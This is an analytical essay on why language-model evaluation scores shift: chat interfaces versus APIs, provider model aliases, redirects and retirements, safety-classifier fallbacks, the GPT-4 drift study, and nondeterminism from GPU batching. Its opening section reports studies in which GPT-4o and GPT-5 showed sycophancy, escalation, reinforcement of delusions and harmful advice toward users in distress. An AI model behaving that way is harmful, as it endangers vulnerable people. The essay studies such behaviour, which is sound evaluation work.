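Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushback, calming the conversation, changing the subject and referring the user to help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The score is the sum of these ratings per turn, averaged over turns and conversations, so it can exceed 3. The human graders' averages follow, with standard errors (the typical size of chance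 error in an average) in brackets.

| Model and interface | Negative behaviours per turn | Positive behaviours per turn | Referring the user to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.27) |

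GPT-4o behaved much better in ChatGPT than through the API, with about 40% fewer negative behaviours and eight times the positive score. (The paper's text attributes the eightfold difference to GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but the scores fit GPT-4o.) GPT-5 did slightly worse in ChatGPT than through the API. A researcher who used only the API would have found GPT-5 about a sixth as harmful as GPT-4o by the negative score, but in ChatGPT it was a third as harmful.

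The evidence for a difference between interfaces is stronger for GPT-4o than for GPT-5. If we treat the conversations as independent, both of GPT-4o's gaps are nearly three times their standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. GPT-5's gaps are 0.4 and 1.8 times their standard errors, so 14 conversations per condition aren't enough to show that its two interfaces differ. The safest reading is that ChatGPT made GPT-4o behave better and had no clear effect on GPT-5.

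Routing could explain this. If ChatGPT sent some of the most worrying messages from GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5, those conversations would look like a mixture of the two models, and GPT-5's own conversations would change little. GPT-4o's improvements fit this explanation. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed more positive than negative behaviour in three of the five conversations that began with signs of mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracy theories, where a filter for acute distress has less to detect. However, a system prompt with instructions about mental health could produce the same pattern, and Kirgis and colleagues could not see which model wrote each reply.

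### The reversal between August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October with Spiral-Bench's results from mid-August for the same 14 openings. GPT-4o's scores were about the same, but GPT-5's balance of positive and negative behaviour reversed. In August it showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October positive behaviour was ahead by a similar order of magnitude. These figures come from the GPT-5 grader. The human graders, who saw only the October conversations, gave positive behaviour a smaller lead, 5.05 to 1.95.

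Several weaknesses in the comparison could have produced a false reversal. The August data came from an earlier benchmark that others had run for a different purpose, although the benchmark's creator is one of the paper's six authors. Kirgis and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, which can alter requests before they reach the model. The graders agreed only moderately. The correlation for total positive and negative behaviour in each turn was 0.52 between the two humans and 0.65 to 0.67 between each human and GPT-5. For harmful advice, the correlation between the two humans was just 0.09.

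None of these weaknesses explains a reversal in one model alone. A change in the simulated user, the grading or OpenRouter's general handling of requests should also have changed GPT-4o's scores, but they remained stable. Disagreement over individual replies partly averages out over 280 turns. A fault that affected only GPT-5's endpoint remains possible.

Results may also differ because the model itself changed. gpt-5-chat-latest was an alias for whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT was using, and on 3 October OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant that it had trained to recognise distress and calm conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares this version with the one from 15 August. On a test involving signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of replies that met OpenAI's policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. On emotional dependence, it rose from 50.7%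 to 97.6%. Factual accuracy on the SimpleQA benchmark fell only slightly, from 46% to 44%.

OpenAI built the two mental health tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, which exaggerates the improvement. The direction and subject of the change still match what Kirgis and colleagues found, so the reversal is probably real. The reversal is weaker evidence for their broader claim that a model can change from one day to the next while its version stays the same, because OpenAI had replaced the version behind an alias that it reserved the right to repoint. It also announced the change to ChatGPT's model the same day. By October, the August score no longer described the model behind the alias.

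### Moderation in web interfaces and APIs

The results for GPT-4o suggest that chat products are more cautious than APIs. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They wrote 100 sensitive questions and statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other topics such as crime. During one week in October 2025, they sent each prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the web interface, collecting 400 replies. Two of the researchers together judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more filtered or restricted. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same pairs separately.

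| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that web interfaces consistently apply stricter moderation, because all three judges (the researchers, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku) lean that way for both products. The researchers' own result is too small to support this. Across both products, they found the web reply more moderated in nine pairs and the API reply more moderated in five. If each of those 14 pairs were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time. GPT-4o's split was 36 to 22, which would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Only Claude Haiku found a clear difference, but its judgements of ChatGPT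 matched the researchers' on 14% of the statements.

A fourth method weakens the case further. Lipphardt and colleagues used a classifier they had trained earlier to label single replies as moderated or not. It flagged more web replies than API replies for ChatGPT (86% against 26%) but fewer for Gemini (78% against 89%). The averages, 82% for web and 58% for API, fit the pattern but combine these opposite results. In both cases, the interface with the longer replies had more of them flagged. Long replies have more room for warnings and caveats, so the classifier may be responding partly to length.

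The researchers submitted each statement to each interface only once, so the results don't show how often two replies from the same interface would differ by as much. Even a real difference would be hard to attribute to moderation, because the researchers gave the API a short instruction as its system prompt but typed it into the user's message on the web, where ChatGPT and Gemini could add their own system prompts. It is also unclear whether the API ran ChatGPT's version of GPT-5 or the separate version that OpenAI sells to developers.

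*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) later found a difference in the other direction. It gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both chat interfaces and APIs, and their answers showed less hostility through the API. Hostility on a questionnaire is not the same as willingness to discuss a sensitive topic, but the result is another reason to measure a chat product's effect on each behaviour separately instead of assuming that the product makes a model more careful.

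### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Outsiders can usually only infer what a product's layers do, but in April 2026 Anthropic described three of its own product changes in detail. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to those changes and reports that the API was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At high effort, the models sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic announced the change in the product and let users choose another level, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

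On 26 March, Anthropic changed what Claude Code did when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The cached computation for the conversation was gone by then, so the model had to process the whole conversation again. To reduce this processing, Claude Code was supposed to remove the model's older reasoning once and then keep new reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, it removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. The model could still see which files it had edited, but it lost more and more of its reasons for the edits. Users noticed that it repeated itself, forgot things and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

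On 16 April, with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to correct the model's tendency to be wordy. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Anthropic later measured a 3% drop on one coding evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error. A drop on one test out of many could be chance, but the same drop in two models makes that less likely.

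Between early March and late April, an evaluator who ran Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at its default settings could therefore have tested five configurations of the same model: high effort, medium effort, high effort with the reasoning bug, medium effort with the reasoning bug, and high effort with the length limit. Calling the model through the API with a fixed effort level and system prompt would have avoided all three changes.

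Anthropic's internal tests failed in a different way each time. They showed that lower effort made the model slightly less intelligent and its replies much faster, but Anthropic misjudged whether users would accept that tradeoff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and automated tests normally run without a break. Human and automated code reviews missed it, as did several kinds of software test. Many employees were using internal builds, and even when they tried the public version, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

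The length instruction passed several weeks of testing because the evaluations Anthropic had chosen showed no loss. The 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, a method called ablation. The changes also overlapped, and each affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more employees use the public version.

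One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing benchmark results that used an older one. The same objection applies whenever a developer updates a product without rerunning its benchmarks. The published score is still correct for the configuration tested, but users may no longer have access to that configuration.

### Choosing an interface for the research question

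The API, used with a model snapshot, a written system prompt and explicit settings, is a sensible way to test whether a model has changed or whether one model is better than another. However, the result may not hold for people who use the chat product.

Evaluators have to test the product to find out what users experience, such as whether ChatGPT refers someone in crisis to help. Comparing scores from two dates can show that the product changed, but not which part changed. Such tests are also slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that rate five runs of 858 questions take about 86 hours. Providers' terms of service may restrict automated use of a chat product, and copying text by hand limits a study to small samples, such as the 14 conversations per condition that Kirgis and colleagues ran.

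OpenAI's "chat-latest" alias gives API users ChatGPT's current model without the product's layers. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI pointed it at the newest model in ChatGPT and advised developers to use other GPT-6 models in their own products. The alias is an easy way to test ChatGPT's current model but a poor choice for comparisons over time, because the model behind it is meant to change.

To measure what a chat product adds to a model, an evaluator needs to test the product and the API at the same time, with the same questions and several runs on each. Repeated runs show how much the answers vary within one interface, and testing both at the same time keeps an update from being mistaken for an effect of the product. Evaluators of coding agents also have to choose between testing the product and testing the model. A company deciding whether to buy Claude Code should test Claude Code, while a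 researcher tracking Claude models from year to year should use a simple harness that stays the same.

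## How a model name can come to mean a different model

An unchanged harness can still test different models, because it identifies the model only by name and the provider decides which model that name refers to. Providers reassign names for reasons such as releasing an improved version or freeing servers used by an old model. They announce most changes, but evaluators can easily miss the announcements because the code keeps running and the replies look normal.

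### From a name to a model

The provider's software looks up the model name in each request. A snapshot name refers to one fixed version, while an alias refers to whichever version the provider has currently assigned to it. If the provider has retired the model, the software either returns an error or redirects the request to another model.

On 13 January 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI pointed the alias gpt-realtime-mini, which names a small voice model, at a snapshot dated 15 December 2025. It told users who needed the earlier version to request gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. An evaluator who ran the same code on 12 January and 14 January, requesting "gpt-realtime-mini" each time, would have tested two different models. Requesting gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 would have led to the same model both times.

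Some aliases switch to a different model every few weeks. OpenAI introduced "chat-latest" on 5 May 2026 and had updated it five times by 24 November. Until June the alias stood for the newest Instant model in ChatGPT, but since August it has stood for the newest model available to paying subscribers. Its monthly scores over that period would therefore come from several models, not all of them successors in the same series.

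The form of a model name doesn't show whether the name is an alias. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names starting with the Claude 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that the newer names point to the latest version.

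### What each provider promises

| Provider | Names meant to stay fixed | Names meant to move | Minimum notice of retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots | Aliases such as "chat-latest" | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | Every full model ID, dated or not | Short names of models older than Claude 4.6 | 60 days |
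| Google | "Stable" models | Names with "latest", after 2 weeks' notice by email | 2 weeks for previews |

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise, which is that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and releases any new version under a new ID. The promise excludes the software around the model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. If a stable ID starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an update to this software the most likely cause. Two scores from the same ID therefore come from the same weights, but the safeguards may have changed between the runs, and they can affect a score as much as they did for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond.

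Google promises less. Its stable models "usually don't change", which leaves the exceptions to Google.

OpenAI has repaired models without renaming them. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a bug in how both models processed images and recommended that developers rerun any evaluations with image inputs. A chart-reading score from 24 September is therefore not comparable with one from 26 September. OpenAI had made a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March and told users that no action was required. In February it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said the weights were unchanged, which outsiders cannot directly check.

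Providers don't always keep to their notice periods. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. OpenAI allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no such reason here. On 26 February 2026, Google announced in its release notes that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days later, on 9 March. Anthropic has narrowly met its minimum, giving between 60 and 62 days' notice for each of the six models whose retirement dates it announced in 2026.

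### Redirects, and the case of Together AI

When Google switched off Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it redirected the name gemini-3-pro-preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 8 October 2026 it did the same with two stable models, sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for eight weeks. Google's description of its naming system gives gemini-3.5-flash as the example of a stable name, so an evaluator who followed the advice to choose a specific stable model could still have tested that model's successor.

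Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that in January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts models whose weights are public, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. An evaluator who ran a benchmark under the first name in December 2025 and repeated it in February 2026 would have tested a model with about 7 billion weights, then a newer one about twice that size. If the harness, the questions and the requested name were the same in both runs, the evaluator might wrongly attribute a higher score to luck or better serving software, or a lower one to Together AI degrading the model.

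Together AI announced the redirect publicly, but Chauvin still describes it as silent because callers who missed the announcement could keep using the old name. He and his colleagues had detected the change from outside, using a statistical method. He first lists it among the undisclosed changes they found, then corrects himself, so even people who monitor APIs can evidently miss an announcement.

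A redirect to another model is often better than an error for a company running a product, because its service stays up. But it is worse for an evaluator, who gets a complete set of plausible scores for the wrong model instead of results that are obviously missing.

The evaluator in this example can still repeat the December test, because Mistral published the older model's weights and anyone can download them. Google has not published the weights of Gemini 3.7 Flash, so evaluators can't repeat a test of that model this way.

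### When only some requests go to another model

A redirect sends every request for a model name to a different model. Providers can also reroute individual requests, usually because a safety classifier has flagged them. The evaluation result is then an average over two models, and the second model answers the most sensitive questions.

On Anthropic's API, a request falls back to another model only if the evaluator asks for it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a request can name up to three models to try if the requested model's safety classifiers decline it. The evaluator can instead enter "default", and Anthropic then chooses a model according to the type of refusal. Anthropic may change these choices over time, so "default", like an alias, can refer to different models at different times. An evaluator who wants to repeat the test later should name the fallback model.

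The reply names the model that produced it and lists each attempt. Once a fallback model has answered, Anthropic sends later turns of the conversation straight to that model for about an hour. One flagged message in turn 3 can therefore change which model answers turns 4 to 20. Anthropic recognises the conversation by a hash (a short code computed from its text), so a harness that replays the same scripted conversation within the hour could also reach the fallback model directly.

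Inspect, the open-source evaluation harness from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes it easy to switch on fallback models. A run with fallbacks enabled may record one model name in its settings but contain answers from two or three models.

When OpenAI's safeguards block an API request, the API returns an error with the code "cyber_policy", and OpenAI can suspend access for a user or a whole organisation after repeated flags, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI's coding product Codex has instead sent flagged requests to a different model. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, reports that Codex sent flagged requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, and showed this in a notice and in the model field of the response logs.

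### What the reply proves

Most APIs return a model name with each reply, and the easiest way to check for a substitution is to compare that name with the one requested. Google Cloud defines the modelVersion field in *GenerateContentResponse* as the version used to generate the response. If the field is accurate, the log of a request for Gemini 3.7 Flash will contain the name Gemini 3.8 Flash when that model answered it.

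A difference between the model names in the request and the response is strong evidence of a substitution, since a provider has little reason to report one that didn't happen. A matching name is much weaker evidence that the requested model answered, because the provider's software fills in the response field and may copy the name from the request. In Anthropic's fallback record, one entry repeats the name the caller sent, and another always gives the full ID of the model that took over. Even an accurate name doesn't show whether the provider has made a repair such as OpenAI's image fix.

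OpenAI has also returned a code called system_fingerprint with some replies. It identifies the configuration of the servers and software that run the model. Developers can use it with a seed, a number that fixes the random choices during sampling. OpenAI expects mostly identical outputs if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, but does not guarantee them.

The fingerprint is an unreliable sign of model updates. A developer who sent four requests for gpt-3.5-turbo got one fingerprint three times and a different one once, according to *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Several configurations were apparently running at the same time, so a new fingerprint might just mean that a request had reached a different server. The more frequent fingerprint also appeared under the dated name gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. This is consistent with the undated name being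 an alias for the dated one, but two different models could also share a configuration.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of version drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. It used a temperature of 0.1 and the default system prompt. One task was to decide whether a number is prime, with a prompt to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

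These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version tested only numbers that were prime, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this could not show whether a model can tell primes from composites. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%. An update that changed only the model's usual guess could therefore make the score collapse, even if the model was no worse at math.

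The revised test has 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and its results partly support the objection. In June, GPT-4 labelled about 488 of the primes and 499 of the composites as composite. Those answers score about 50% on the balanced test but would have scored just 2.4% on primes alone. The original primes-only test therefore greatly exaggerated how badly the June version performed.

Accuracy still fell, though. The March version scored 84% on a balanced test, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer. It usually wrote out the steps, finding the square root and trying the smaller primes one by one, in replies that averaged 638 characters. The June version's replies averaged four characters, the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues stopped asking for step-by-step reasoning, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of March's 33-point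 advantage came from steps that the June version no longer wrote.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, which is what a model can do with a suitable prompt, from behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. The June version's behaviour had clearly changed, because it did not follow an instruction that the March version followed. But it might still have been able to test a number for divisibility if another prompt had made it write out the steps. Showing a loss of capability would require trying a range of prompts on both versions and finding that none restored the June version's score.

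Part of GPT-3.5's improvement between March and June came from a change in the order in which it wrote its reasoning and its answer. In March it tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards, so it could correctly work out that 17077 is prime and still fail, because the grader used the first answer. In June it reasoned first and answered last. However, it also improved by about ten points without step-by-step prompting.

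Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to how the first version of the paper tested code. It counted a program as a success only if it ran exactly as the model had written it. The June models often put formatting marks around their code. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but the marks also stop the code from running, so correct programs failed the test. Chen and colleagues now describe the result as an increase in formatting mistakes. This is a problem for software that runs the output directly, but it is not evidence that the models became worse at programming.

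The revised paper also includes a task with more than two possible answers, counting the "happy numbers" in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average reply shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. In June it nearly always answered 0 or 1. The change therefore affected more than questions about primes, apparently for the same reason, which is that GPT-4 gave a short guess instead of working through a long calculation.

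The study compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered as separate snapshots, and the researchers chose which one to query. It therefore did not test whether OpenAI secretly altered GPT-4, though many people cite it as proof of that. An evaluator who had specified the March snapshot would not have been affected by the June release. The study shows how much can change when an alias moves from one snapshot to the next, as happened again in 2025 with the alias behind GPT-5's reversal on mental health conversations. Checking whether a snapshot itself stays the same requires repeated tests of one name over time.

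### Eighteen months of one prediction task

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tested how well four GPT models could predict a material's bandgap from its chemical formula. The bandgap, measured in electronvolts (eV), is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and it separates metals from semiconductors and insulators. They repeated the evaluation at several points over 18 months, with data up to December 2025, using the same prompts and test set each time. In their evaluations, they asked about each material ten times at temperature 0.1 and used the most common answer.

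They measured the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and so gives large mistakes more weight. The variation is the largest difference between any one evaluation and the model's average.

| Model | Average error (eV) | Largest deviation from the average | The same deviation in eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% | 0.1 |
| GPT fine-tuned for materials science | 0.84 | 13% | 0.1 |
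| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% | 0.8 |

Venugopal and colleagues attribute only GPT-4o's change to a specific event, an "endpoint change" on 20 November 2024 that they call an undocumented update. OpenAI did document the release of a new snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, that day. If the researchers were requesting an alias that moved to the new snapshot, the jump reflects a change of version, and a dated name would have avoided it. However, OpenAI's entry for that day does not mention an alias moving, and the results give only the short name "GPT-4o". The version strings the researchers recorded would show which explanation is right.

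The size of the jump is also uncertain. The text describes a shift of nearly half a unit within a day, but 43% of GPT-4o's average error is about 0.8 eV. Either other changes added to the jump, or the text mistakenly gives the percentage as a number of units.

The other three models' variation has no identified cause. Venugopal and colleagues mention both changes by the provider and the models' own randomness, but the published table doesn't separate the two. The largest deviation also tends to grow with the number of evaluations, even if the provider changes nothing. However, the test set is a fifth of the full dataset, or about 7,700 materials. If every evaluation used all of them, randomness in individual answers should mostly average out, and even a 9% deviation would be hard to explain by chance.

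A change in formatting could also contribute. The researchers excluded any material for which none of the ten replies contained a readable number. If a model began to wrap its numbers in more text, some materials could drop out. That would change the test set, and therefore the error, even if the model's capability stayed the same. Reporting the number of exclusions at each date would reveal this.

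The study is good evidence that a scientist who relied on these API names got noticeably different errors at different times, but weak evidence that OpenAI altered fixed snapshots. Running the tests twice on each date would have shown how much of the variation was noise, and querying a dated snapshot alongside the alias would have shown how much came from the alias switching to a different model.

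### After retirement

Researchers can settle doubts like these only while the models still run. Once Anthropic has retired a model, its API returns a "not found" error for requests to that model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers then lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date.

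A model may remain available elsewhere for a while after its developer's API stops serving it. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud platform set their own retirement dates for Claude models, and OpenAI may in some cases sell a customer dedicated capacity after a shutdown. These services use a different endpoint, so a difference in score could come from the new host's serving software. OpenAI's list of available models can include each model's shutdown date, which a harness can read before a long study begins.

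A provider can also close a model to new users while existing users keep access. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. A team that had not used them may therefore be unable to check Lipphardt and colleagues' comparison of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web and through the API.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo ran their experiment with simulated users on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, so nobody can repeat that half of the experiment through Google's API. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. Until then, anyone can still use it to make the second set of ordinary runs that the study lacked.

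## Why the same model gives different answers to the same request

Two identical requests can get different replies even when the model name refers to the same weights both times. On most hosted models, neither temperature 0 nor a fixed seed makes the text repeat, because the model's probabilities shift slightly from one request to the next.

### Sums that depend on their order

Models do much of their arithmetic in number formats with few digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can store 1 and roughly 1.0078 but nothing in between, so the computer rounds any result between them to the nearer one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, which add up to 1.0043.

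| Order of addition | First step | Second step | Result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 + 0.0027, then + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043, which rounds up | 1.0078 |
| 0.0016 + 1, then + 0.0027 | 1.0016, which rounds down to 1 | 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 | 1 |

In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these numbers. Extra digits make these differences smaller and rarer but do not remove them. For example, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still depends on the order of addition in FP32.

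A model computes its logits through many layers of sums, often with thousands of terms each. Changing the order of addition can slightly shift all the logits and logprobs.

### How server load changes a reply

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He argues that a common explanation for the changing order misses the main cause. The explanation, which he quotes from Yuan and colleagues, is that a GPU runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. But the GPU programs that produce a model's reply, called kernels, almost never add numbers this way, and if a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results agree to the last bit.

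According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on how many requests the server is handling. The server processes requests that arrive at about the same time as a batch. When the batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can add up all the numbers for one request. When the batch is small, this would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several of them. For example, one core might add 100 numbers in a row, or five cores might add 20 each and then combine their subtotals. The two methods round at different points, so the logits differ slightly.

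Usually the difference has no visible effect. If "408" has a logit of 2 and "418" has a logit of 1, a tiny shift can't reverse their order. But some tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. When the same prompt was run again, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0, the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". After that, the two runs were continuing different texts, which could differ more with each token.

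Setting a seed doesn't prevent rounding differences from changing the answer. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, prints "408" if the number is below the probability of "408", and prints "418" otherwise. With a fixed seed, the number is the same every time, say 0.7310. If the probability of "408" is 0.7311, the software prints "408", but if rounding lowers the probability to 0.7309, it prints "418".

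Other customers' requests affect the model's replies by changing the size of the batch. Batching does not add those customers' text to the model's context. The server would repeat its replies exactly if all its customers sent the same requests at the same times, but a single evaluator cannot control what the others send or when.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

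All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Later differences in the text produced the other variants. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, so a grader checking this fact would have given all 1,000 replies the same mark.

The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since the model, prompt and temperature were unchanged.

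Only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens) needed new kernels, because only they add up many numbers. For matrix multiplication, the lab used the same kernel configuration for every batch size. For attention, it fixed the size of each piece of a sum instead of the number of pieces, so a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

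### The cost of repeatable text and the software that offers it

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the load. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the time to produce 1,000 short replies rose from 26 seconds to 55. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a faster version for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Its average slowdown was 34%, compared with 62% for the lab's 42-second version. In one of the LMSYS tests, the normal mode produced 18 different replies in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode produced one.

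Both of the best-known open-source serving programs now offer such a mode:

- SGLang leaves it off by default. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, it also works at temperatures above 0, where the same seed gives the same reply.
- vLLM's version is still in beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models its developers have tested, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and the supported chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel.

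The batch-invariant mode may not work on every setup. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested the first version of vLLM's code on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test the model that the code's developers used, and vLLM's developers have since added many small models to their tested list. An evaluator can check a particular setup by sending one prompt repeatedly while varying the number of other requests.

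People who run their own servers can switch these modes on, but API customers depend on the provider, which would have to accept slower service. A newer system called LLM-42 could reduce the slowdown. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the server generates text the fast way, periodically checks it against a deterministic calculation, and goes back if the two disagree. Only requests that must produce repeatable text need the extra work.

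### Hosted models at temperature 0

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much hosted models vary on benchmark questions. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks from the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed and ran every task ten times, both with and without worked examples in the prompt.

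On some tasks, the gap between a model's best and worst scores was 5 to 15 percentage points. The results for 100 college mathematics questions, with worked examples, show how much variation a score can hide. Each question in that set is worth one percentage point.

| Model | Identical text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Right in every run | Right in at least one run | Median score |
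|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76 | 89 | 34 | 39 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 50 | 44 | 88 | 69 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 | 25 | 22 | 85 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 22 | 4 | 50 | 22.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0 | 7 | 3 | 75 | 31.5 |

On college mathematics, one of the least stable tasks, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for half of the questions, but it didn't produce identical text in all ten runs for any of them. On a logic task about the order of three objects, it gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but identical text for only 36.8%.

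The paper's abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between best and worst possible performance. This gap is the difference between the last two counts in the table, the questions a model got right at least once and the questions it got right every time. For Mixtral these were 75 and 3, but no single run scored near either number. The gap is easy to misread as one between two runs, and the paper's discussion section contains the same mistake, giving the 72-point difference as an example of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

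Atil and colleagues could not see how the providers served the models. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without any speed optimisations, its output was the same every time. This fits the batching explanation but doesn't prove it, because they had removed several optimisations at once. Rounding may also not explain all the variation. Mixtral's answers varied on 93 of the 100 questions, which seems like a lot to attribute to near-ties. Its host may not have applied temperature 0 properly, or may have used several configurations.

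Longer replies tended to be less stable, and the researchers suggest limiting reply length to reduce the variation. This is risky for an evaluator, because a limit can cut off a reasoning model before it answers. The correlation may also be partly due to harder questions, which lead to both longer replies and more near-ties.

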